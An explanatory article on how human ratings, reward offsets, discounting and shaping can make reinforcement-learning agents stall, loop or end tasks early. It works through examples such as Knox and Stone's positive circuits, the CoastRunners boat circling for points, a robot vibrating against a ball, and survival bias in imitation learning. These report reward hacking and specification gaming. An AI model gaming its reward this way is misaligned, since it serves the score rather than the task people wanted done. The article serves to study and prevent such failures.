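# Do positively skewed human ratings reward AI systems for prolonging or looping interactions?

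## How ratings become rewards, and why the end of a task matters

Many AI systems learn partly from human ratings. A person judges what a system does or writes, software turns the judgement into a number, and training adjusts the system to earn higher numbers. Chatbot developers routinely use versions of this method, which researchers earlier used to teach simulated robots and simple game-playing programs.

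Suppose a person asks an assistant to file twelve receipts and gives a thumbs-up after each good step. The thumbs-up stop when the last receipt is filed. This is a problem if training has shaped the assistant to collect as many thumbs-up as possible rather than to get receipts filed, because finishing cuts off the praise that further steps might have earned. The assistant would get more by checking every receipt twice, and might also get more by taking one out and filing it again. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) describe nearly the same situation with a robot whose trainer teaches it to come to her by rewarding every move in the right direction. They separate the task objective (reach the trainer) from the learning objective (for instance, the largest sum of future reward), and note that an agent can do very well on its learning objective while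 failing the task.

People seem to praise more than they blame. This would lead an assistant to stall only if several other assumptions also held, and at least one of them usually fails in the most common way of training chatbots.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The *agent* is the thing that learns and acts, here the filing assistant. An *action* is something it can do at a given moment, such as putting the top receipt in the March folder. The *state* is the situation it acts in, here which receipts are still in the box. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat whose whole policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The *reward*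 is the number that follows an action, say +1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for silence.

Most agents of this kind do not simply chase the next reward. They maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, much as a fruit picker might judge a job by the whole season's pay. Later rewards usually count for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

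At γ = 1, praise for the twelfth receipt counts as much as praise for the first. At γ = 0.9, a thumbs-up ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of one now. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such learning *myopic*. How much a given γ discounts a reward one second away depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention a project with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 0.13 of an immediate one.

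An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end, such as one box of receipts or one game of chess. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the ending as a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0. A *continuing task* has no such ending. The thermostat's job, for example, goes on as long as someone lives in the house.

The end of a task matters because an agent that files the last receipt moves into a state worth exactly zero. If a new box arrives as soon as the old one is done, and the learning method counts praise for the new box as a consequence of finishing the old one, then finishing leads to more praise. The person, the receipts and the thumbs-up are the same in both cases, and the designer has changed only whether the method counts later praise as a result of finishing.

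### Three routes from judgement to learner

The most direct way to turn ratings into rewards is to have people give praise and blame as the system acts. In Knox and Stone's experiments, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a small grid, using one key worth +1 and another worth −1. Faster pressing meant stronger feedback. Since people react late, the software credited each press to what the robot had been doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. The experiments built on TAMER, a method the same two researchers introduced in 2009. TAMER continually updates a model that predicts the trainer's feedback. In its original form, it picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward and ignores later rewards (γ = 0).

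Such feedback may not be a reward at all. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this doubt as the central theoretical contribution of the work on live training. "Good!" may mean "that was the right action" or "that was better than what you usually do". *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) bases its COACH method on the second reading, in which praise indicates how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. An agent that interprets praise this way has much less reason to accumulate it.

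Rewards can also be learned from comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes a rating, such as a score from 1 to 10 for one piece of behaviour, from a comparison, in which a person says which of two pieces is better or calls it a tie. Comparisons can't pile up at the top of a scale as ratings can, because every winner comes with a loser. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

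The remaining route uses a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. No one can sit through the thousands of hours of practice that a modern agent needs. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions. These routes overlap, since comparisons are usually used to train a reward model, and TAMER had earlier used a similar model of its trainer. Whether an agent learns to stall depends on which number finally reaches the learner, and when.

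With language models the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert sets out the version that was standard around the time ChatGPT appeared:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model on their choices. For InstructGPT, the best-known early case, this step used 33,000 prompts.
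3. The language model writes answers to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without an explicit reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describes it as the main one-stage alternative. As of 2026, the leading chatbots go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

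In the standard setup, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reward model scores it once. Developers usually set γ to 1. That would be the worst possible choice for the filing assistant, but it does no harm here because there are no later scores to add up.

### Delay, longer conversations and repetition

"The system drags things out" can mean at least three things. *Delayed completion* means that a task has an end, but the agent reaches it later than it could have or never reaches it. *Extended conversation* means more turns with the person, whether or not there is a task. For example, the assistant might finish filing the receipts and then ask whether to go through last year's as well. *Repeated behaviour* means that the agent repeats whatever earned praise before, such as adding a cheerful remark after every receipt because one once got a thumbs-up.

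Prolonging a conversation and delaying a task are different, and either can happen without the other. A cheerful remark can extend a conversation without slowing the task. An assistant that silently checks everything twice delays the job without keeping anyone talking, and a conversation about a bereavement has no completion to delay. A simulated robot walking in circles is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot prolongs its chats. Long replies are also distinct from long conversations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a bias towards verbosity among the faults that RLHF can amplify, but a model can write a very long answer and still end the conversation with it.

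### Generous raters, added constants and paying loops

Discussions of this problem tend to conflate three possible causes. One is that people give mostly positive ratings, which by itself does little to reward prolonging a task. If a person gives +1 for each newly filed receipt and stays silent otherwise, every rating is positive, yet the system gains nothing by dawdling. With γ below 1, dawdling even reduces the total discounted reward, because it delays the praise.

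Adding a constant to the reward for every step, however, can change which policy is best when a task ends. Suppose each step costs 1 point, so that finishing in three steps scores −3 and finishing in ten scores −10. The quick route is better. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the quick route scores +3 and the slow one +10, so the slow route is now better, even though the ranking of individual steps hasn't changed. In a continuing task, the same 2 points would raise every option equally, and Knox and Stone note that the best policy stays the same.

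Constants like this can distort an agent's behavior even when no human is giving generous ratings. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a world with three states in which the agent can either shuttle between two of them until time runs out or step into the third and end the episode. The agent maximizes its total reward by shuttling when every reward is +1 and by leaving when every reward is −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in agents that learned by imitation. Agents trained with an always-positive reward formula failed the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. With an always-negative formula, agents ended their episodes sooner and succeeded less often in environments where an episode could end in more than one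 way.

*FrameThinker* (2025) describes a more recent case, involving a model that answers questions about long videos by calling up frames over several turns. The developers gave the model a reward of 0.2 for each turn, up to a total of 0.6, to encourage more thorough reasoning. The average number of turns rose above three, and then training collapsed. Although the cap limited the gain from extra turns, the model learned to produce just enough valid syntax to trigger another turn and followed it with a random answer.

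Learning rewards from comparisons can also add an arbitrary constant, because comparisons show which behaviour is better but not which reward should count as zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that when tasks vary in length, the choice of zero can determine whether ending a task is worthwhile.

The third candidate is a rewarding loop, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. A trainer whose feedback is mostly negative can still create one if praise outweighs blame around one small circle of squares on the grid. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback had created at least one such loop. A single loop is enough to make an agent that looks far enough ahead keep circling instead of finishing the task.

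### When stalling would pay

For the filing assistant to gain by putting off the end, four things must hold together:

- reward arrives repeatedly, so that more steps can mean more reward;
- the system can affect how long the interaction lasts;
- the system's training counts future reward;
- ending brings nothing comparable to what continuing would bring.

Whether an agent is rewarded repeatedly depends partly on design. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes a reward for the final answer alone, rewards given at every turn, and a single reward at the end that merges the rewards from all the turns. The merged reward has the same total as rewards given turn by turn, so it gives no protection against prolonged interactions if it still grows with the number of turns. Human trainers, however, may tire of giving praise. *Interactive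 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* mentions an earlier agent in an online chat room that ran into trouble because its users' feedback dwindled.

Designers can also prevent the agent from affecting how long an interaction lasts. Christiano and colleagues did this in their robot tasks, where falling over brought a penalty instead of ending the run. They made the change because the ending gave away information about the task, but it also meant that no behaviour could make a run longer or shorter. A chatbot has only partial influence over the length of a conversation, because it can ask another question but the user can still close the window.

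TAMER ignores future reward, and standard RLHF has none to count. Some newer methods for training conversational systems do count it. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, assigns a reward to each turn and credits a reply with the discounted rewards of the turns that follow. It therefore combines repeated rewards with credit for future ones, but these alone are not enough to make a conversation run long.

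People most easily overlook the condition of what happens after a task ends, because finishing feels like a success. Knox and Stone observe that an agent receiving plentiful praise is "effectively penalized" for reaching its goal, since it then stops receiving those rewards. A large enough reward for finishing might make up for this, or a new task might if it starts immediately. They consider the new task closer to life, because an animal that finishes one activity can usually seek rewards in another.

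All four conditions concern delay and extended conversation, but repetition requires much less. A myopic agent (γ = 0) has no incentive to prolong an interaction, yet it will still make its cheerful remark after every receipt if the remark got a thumbs-up last time.

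## Why a paying loop can be worth more than finishing

### A constant added to every step

An agent that counts future reward compares whole routes, and some routes are longer than others. Take an episode of T steps and add the same reward offset, c, to every step. The return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or simply by cT when γ = 1. The increase depends on the number of steps and not on what the agent does during them. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, a three-step episode gains 5.42 and a ten-step episode gains 13.03, so the offset gives the longer one an advantage of 7.61. At γ = 0 both gain 2, and the offset makes no difference.

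Even a tiny offset can make a longer route worth more. Suppose the filing assistant earns +1 for each newly filed receipt and nothing for checking one. At γ = 1, it earns 12 whether it files the twelve receipts in 12 steps or takes 24 steps by also checking each one. If the person adds a tenth of a point at every step out of general goodwill, the assistant earns 13.2 without checking and 14.4 with it. Positive ratings act as an offset when the person is generous at every step, whether or not the step made progress.

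The offset can change the best policy only if the agent can change T. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a task *variable-horizon* if runs of different lengths are possible from at least one of its states. Tasks that end at a goal are typically variable-horizon. So was the three-state world in *DERAIL*, where leaving was best when each step earned −1 and shuttling was best when each step earned +1. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes the case in between, where each step earns 0 and all policies are equally good.

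In a task that never ends, the offset adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy when γ is below 1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but learning can suffer. Naik and colleagues give the example of three states visited in a fixed circle, where one of the three moves gives a reward of 3 and the others give nothing. At γ = 0.99 the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a learner must detect differences of one or two points between values near 100. A large offset makes those values larger without changing the differences. When *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in a set of simulated control tasks, almost every combination of task and algorithm failed catastrophically. Because these tasks had no end for the agents to put off, the failures reflect poor learning rather than an incentive to stall.

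Endings matter because the agent stops collecting the offset c there. If it collected c forever, it would gain c/(1 − γ). A designer who knew c could therefore cancel its effect by replacing c with c/(1 − γ) on the last step, so that every episode gained the same amount regardless of length. This is impossible at γ = 1, where the amount is infinite.

### How much finishing has to pay

The same sum shows how large a reward for finishing must be to draw an agent out of a loop. Consider a loop that pays 0.5 at every step. Staying in it forever is worth

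0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

An agent one step from the goal does better by finishing only if the finishing reward is larger than this.

| Discount factor γ | The finishing reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | about 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | no finite amount is enough |

The 0.99 example comes from Knox and Stone's 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, which named this the *positive circuits problem*. The paper misprints the sum as 100, although its text gives about 50. The longer article that followed has the correct figure.

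Fifty points is a lot to ask of a trainer, who in the water-finding task would have had to press the praise key about fifty times for a single step of about 0.8 seconds. The finishing reward must be even larger if the goal is further away, because that reward is discounted too. At γ = 0.9, if the agent reaches the goal on its tenth step and earns nothing on the way, the finishing reward must exceed 12.9 rather than 5.

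At γ = 1 the loop has no finite value, so Knox and Stone conclude that a best policy never reaches the goal, however large the reward there is. But actual training runs stop. If a run stopped after 400 steps, the loop would be worth at most 200, and a finishing reward of 201 would beat it. All these thresholds describe the best policy for a given set of rewards, and an agent that has not yet discovered the loop may keep finishing for some time.

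### Which ratings contain a paying loop

A *positive cycle* is a repeatable sequence of states and actions that starts and ends in the same state and whose total reward per round is greater than zero. If a robot is praised for driving into a wall and the action leaves it where it was, that single action is a positive cycle. Knox and Stone extend the idea to tasks with continuous positions, such as driving a car, where the agent returns to roughly the same region but may take a different path each time.

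If one round takes k steps and pays r₀, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, then going round forever is worth

(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁)/(1 − γᵏ)

As γ approaches 1, the numerator approaches the undiscounted sum of the rewards in one round and the denominator approaches 0. The value of any positive cycle therefore grows without limit, even if the total reward per round is small.

Two sets of ratings for the same small, hypothetical task show what creates such a cycle. A robot is in a corridor with a start, a middle square and a goal. It can move forward or back, or bump into a wall and stay where it is. Two trainers, Ana and Ben, rate its moves differently, but each always gives the same move the same rating.

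| Move | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | +1 | +1 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −1 |
| Middle to goal | +1 | +1 |
| Into the wall at the start | −1 | 0 |
| Into the wall at the middle | −1 | 0 |
| Kinds of move praised and blamed | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| One round trip, start to middle and back | +1 | 0 |

Ana's ratings are balanced, but they contain a positive cycle because she praises the step forward and says nothing about the step back. Ben's ratings contain no positive cycle, even though they lean towards praise. He would give almost nothing but praise to a robot that rarely turned back.

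Ana's robot also shows that looping can be worth more than finishing even when γ is fairly low. At the middle square it can finish and earn 1. If it turns back and shuttles forever, it earns 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²). That is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.618. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives this figure for an agent that earns a fixed reward for copying an expert's action and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.9, shuttling is worth 4.74 times as much as finishing. If the agent instead loses as much for a wrong action as it gains for a right one, shuttling is worth −1/(1 + γ), so finishing is always worth more. The same values apply to Ben's robot at the middle square.

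Positive skew still makes it more likely that a loop earns net reward. Even a small grid has many cycles, and a trainer who praises freely has to keep the total reward on every one of them at or below zero. If the trainer never gives blame, any praised move on a cycle makes that cycle's total positive. Praise for filing new receipts avoids this problem only if filed receipts can't be unfiled.

### Episodes of fixed length

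Giving every episode the same number of steps removes the effect of an offset, but not the incentive to loop.

If Ana's robot has exactly ten steps, gets no further reward after it reaches the goal, and γ is 1, then going straight to the goal earns 2 points and shuttling for all ten steps earns 5. The best plan is to make four round trips and then walk to the goal, which earns 6 points and gets the robot there on the last possible step. Anyone who recorded only whether it reached the goal in time would count this as a success.

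To carry out such a plan, an agent has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0 or jump to another for +1, but every step after the jump gives −1. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it can observe the remaining time. Otherwise every moment looks the same, and its best option is never to jump. Waiting earns no reward in this example, so the delay comes entirely from the penalties that follow the jump.

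Standard control tasks can also reward waiting. In one of Pardo and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the agent received a bonus for staying alive. When γ was 1 and the agent had no information about the time left, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. A fall ended the episode, so the number of steps could vary up to the limit, and the bonus therefore worked as a positive offset.

### Offsets below zero

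A negative constant reverses the incentive. Subtracting 2 from every step of the filing job means each newly filed receipt earns −1 instead of +1. Filing all twelve now scores −12, while giving up after one scores −1, so the assistant should end the job early if it can. If it can only end the job by filing every receipt, the −1 per step makes it work quickly.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this for a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. The variant knows its environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action certain to end its existence, as long as some other action has a nonzero value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to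 between −1 and 0 reverses the agent's behaviour, even though the gaps between rewards are unchanged, because the value of having ended stays at 0.

### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers often add rewards for progress, called *reward shaping*, because an agent that is rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to reach it. This can accidentally create a loop with a positive total reward, as it did in 1998 for a bicycle-riding agent that rode in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the designer wants to encourage moves towards the goal.

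| Move | Original reward | With +3 for each move forward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The simple bonus makes going forward and back worth +1, or 0.5 a step. At γ = 1, repeating this loop is worth more than the 100 points at the goal. The last column keeps the bonus but subtracts 3 points for every move back, so a round trip loses as many points as it did originally.

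The method in that column comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be an estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each move forward gains 3 and each move back loses 3. To see why the extra rewards cancel, add up the first two on any route, discounting the second:

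γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for the middle state cancel. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. When γ = 1, the total for a loop that returns to s₀ is zero.

When γ is below 1, the shaping rewards around a loop may not sum to zero, but they still give looping no advantage over finishing. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent might be on a square with potential 3, next to another square and a goal that both have potential 0. The agent gets an extra −3 for stepping to the other square and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for returning. One round trip is worth −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.57, and repeating it forever is worth −0.57/(1 − 0.81) = −3. Stepping into the goal instead also gives an extra 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3.

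Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form preserve the best policy, and that any other kind may change it unless the designer can assume more about the task. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For γ = 1, the proof in the slides assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end, so it does not cover an agent that could circle forever.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if an episode can stop in any state, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where it stops and may change the best policy. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends fixes this. Suppose a designer does this for the goal but forgets to do it when a time limit ends the episode. At γ = 1, a robot standing on a square with potential 9 when time runs out keeps 9 points that it would have lost by entering the goal. If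 the reward for finishing is less than 9, the robot scores higher by waiting on that square until time runs out.

A less exact precaution is to reward each milestone only once. If Ana praised only the robot's first arrival at the middle square, further round trips would earn no more praise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)* observes that one-time bonuses don't accumulate the way repeated bonuses do, which is what makes repeated bonuses favour longer runs. One-time bonuses can still change which route is best, for example by making a detour to a milestone worthwhile.

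### Why shaping does not repair human ratings

Ben's ratings already have the right form. If the start, middle and goal have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, then at γ = 1 each of his ratings equals the potential after the move minus the potential before it. Whenever the robot retreats, he takes back the praise he gave for the advance. Ana doesn't, and few people would do so consistently across a whole grid. Knox and Stone suspect that giving feedback with no positive cycles "may be severely unnatural for a trainer".

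Adding potential-based rewards to Ana's ratings can't fix them, because such rewards don't change which policy is best. If the best policy under her ratings is to shuttle, it remains the best policy afterwards. The theorem is useful when the original reward is good, because it guarantees that a designer's hints won't change the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as reward replacement, since its training includes no separate task reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve.

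Potential-based rewards are also a poor match for what people rate. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) notes that a potential can depend on the state but not on the action, whereas a trainer may praise a robot for choosing the right action, such as turning left at a junction. The same paper shows that potential-based shaping has no effect on the average update in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more. It can also make individual updates noisier. Designers who want faster learning therefore have a reason to use bonuses that lack the guarantee.

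People also change their ratings as the agent improves. Ana might cheer the robot's first step forward and say nothing about its fiftieth, even though the square and the move are the same. A fixed potential assigns both steps the same extra reward.

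## Loops recorded in reinforcement-learning agents

Agents have learned to repeat loops of actions that earn reward since at least 1998, mostly with rewards that a programmer wrote or a game supplied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain that experts often replace a reward given only for success with more frequent rewards, which they adjust by trial and error.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

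In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they acknowledge that their reward function rewarded this circling.

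If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it the same distance back. The agent was rewarded for the first half of the lap and not penalised for the second, so every lap increased its total reward.

Later retellings differ on where the bicycle circled and why. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose, describes the bicycle as circling the goal instead of the start. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the behavior to a different reward, a bonus for balancing, which could add up to more than the reward for arriving. The fix depends on which reward was at fault. If it was the progress reward, the penalty for driving away has to match the reward for driving closer. If it was the balancing bonus, the designer has to shrink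 it or increase the reward for reaching the goal. The 1998 passage supports the progress-reward explanation. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined problem, and Ng and colleagues later traced some well-known faults in shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

The soccer robot example comes from the same 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. The robot's designers added a reward for touching the ball, and according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. A goal presumably brought more reward than one touch, but not more than all the touches the robot could fit in beforehand. With a potential-based bonus and γ = 1, the robot would gain a point when it reached the ball and lose it when it moved away, so vibrating would add no net reward.

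### Loops in a game's own score

The best-known loop is in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that OpenAI researchers included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect finishing the race.

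The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI, however, reports that the score came from hitting the targets, with no separate reward for progress around the course. That makes the boat's reward harder to fix than the bicycle's, because potential-based rewards preserve whatever policy the original reward favours. If the designers had made the target rewards cancel around every loop and added nothing else, the agent would have had no incentive to circle or to finish.

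OpenAI's post suggests several remedies but reports no tests of them. One is to have the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. Another is to infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. The researchers also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, so human ratings appear in this case only as a possible remedy.

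*Specification Gaming Examples* contains several more loops of this kind:

- In Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward.
- In Q*bert, an agent lured an opponent off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and then did it again. The loop paid for its own continuation.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent exploited a bug to stay in the last treasure room and collect unlimited points instead of moving to the next level.
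- A line-following robot earned its reward by staying on the track. When it should have followed a curve, it backed along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns.

The list collects striking failures, so it can't show how often agents loop. In its examples, agents trained with quite different methods learned to loop, sometimes for little reward per round.

### Endless rallies in Pong

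A learned reward can produce a loop too. Christiano and colleagues, whose agents learned from comparisons between short clips, tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The early clips showed a beginner's play and did not cover the situations the agent reached as it improved, so the reward model captured only part of what made play good. The main experiments corrected this by collecting comparisons while the agent learned, and 3,300 comparisons were enough for Pong agents to match or come close to agents trained on the real score.

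The agent's long rallies are better evidence for repeated behaviour under an incomplete reward than for delay caused by positive ratings. No person judged those clips. A program compared them and always preferred the clip with the higher real score. The researchers also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, which removes any constant offset that a generous rater might add. They hid the end of each game from the agent, so play looked like one continuous episode with no visible ending to put off.

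### Survival bias in imitation learning

Some of the clearest evidence that positive rewards alone can make an agent stall comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to estimate the probability D that a given move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for moves with a higher D.

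Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways. The three formulas below rank moves in the same order but set the zero point differently.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The first formula gives a small positive reward even for a move that almost certainly wasn't the expert's. Since the end of an episode is normally worth 0, the agent has a reason to keep going (*survival bias*). The second formula gives a small negative reward even for a nearly perfect copy of the expert, so the agent has a reason to stop (*termination bias*).

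*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which looping earns more reward under the first formula than going straight to the goal. The example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through in two moves. A second agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The backward move earns about 0 because the expert never makes it.

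At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a higher discounted return than the detour only if the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the last move's. The first move makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it a D of 1/2. The last move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the first move earns about 63% as much as the last, and the detour's return is about 37% higher than the direct route's, even though both routes end at the same goal.

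In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara extend the comparison to an agent that never finishes. It copies all but the last of the expert's moves, then alternates forever between a wrong move and an expert move that recovers from it, like Ana's robot shuttling beside the goal. If the expert takes ten moves, each with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99, finishing earns a discounted total of 9.6. Looping earns 54.1 if the reward for each wrong move is 0, but only 8.2 if it is −1. The third formula can penalize wrong moves in this way. Jena and colleagues call it *neutral* because its rewards can be positive or negative.

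The bias also shows up in trained agents. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets guide a simulated robot arm to reach or push blocks. An agent trained on 600 of these demonstrations with the always-positive formula completely failed to learn the tasks. The positive rewards came from the formula, not from the people.

The same bias helps when the task is to stay in the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score. Anyone who tested only on such tasks could mistake survival bias for successful imitation.

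### Two remedies and their results

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. The discriminator scores this state too, and the agent keeps collecting that reward as if the episode had continued. An expert who finishes promptly spends a lot of time in this state, so the discriminator can learn to reward reaching it. With this change, the robot arm learned its tasks quickly from the human demonstrations.

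Jena and colleagues tested their neutral formula against this remedy and the two older formulas on five small grid tasks. Each figure below is the success rate across three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Task | What ends an episode early | Always positive | Always negative | Learned end reward | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Reaching the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
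| Locked door | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Four doors | Opening any door; only red counts | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Two doors | Opening the blue door; red must come first | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Lava | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The always-positive formula clearly failed. The neutral formula's lead over the always-negative one is less secure, at roughly two, five and seven episodes out of 60 in the last three tasks. The learned end reward did badly where an episode could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues attribute this to a failure to distinguish good endings from bad ones, although they tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds the practical objection that the method requires designers to add extra end states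 to the environment.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a weakness in the neutral formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises an unskilled agent's moves, so D is low and the supposedly neutral rewards are mostly negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This is most harmful when the task is to stay upright or otherwise survive. All five grid tasks end on success, so they were a fairly mild test of this problem.

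### Ending early to escape a penalty

The clearest case of an agent learning to end episodes early comes from a variation on the four-door task, in which Jena and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5. Under the always-negative formula, the agent then lost 0.69 points at every step, whatever it did. It learned to open the nearest door, because opening any door ended the episode and stopped the losses.

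In the four-door task, where one door was red, the paper reports a success rate of 25% in its text but 38% in its results table. The same penalty led to no successes in the two-door task, which fits an agent that heads straight for the blue door. In the empty room, where the goal was the only way out, it produced a perfect score. The penalty was the same in all three tasks, so its apparent success as a training method depended on where the exits were. A trained discriminator restored most of the lost performance, with 93% success in the four-door task.

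*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a related case from the game Road Runner, in which an agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second, rather than to avoid a penalty at every step.

### Endings in systems from 2026

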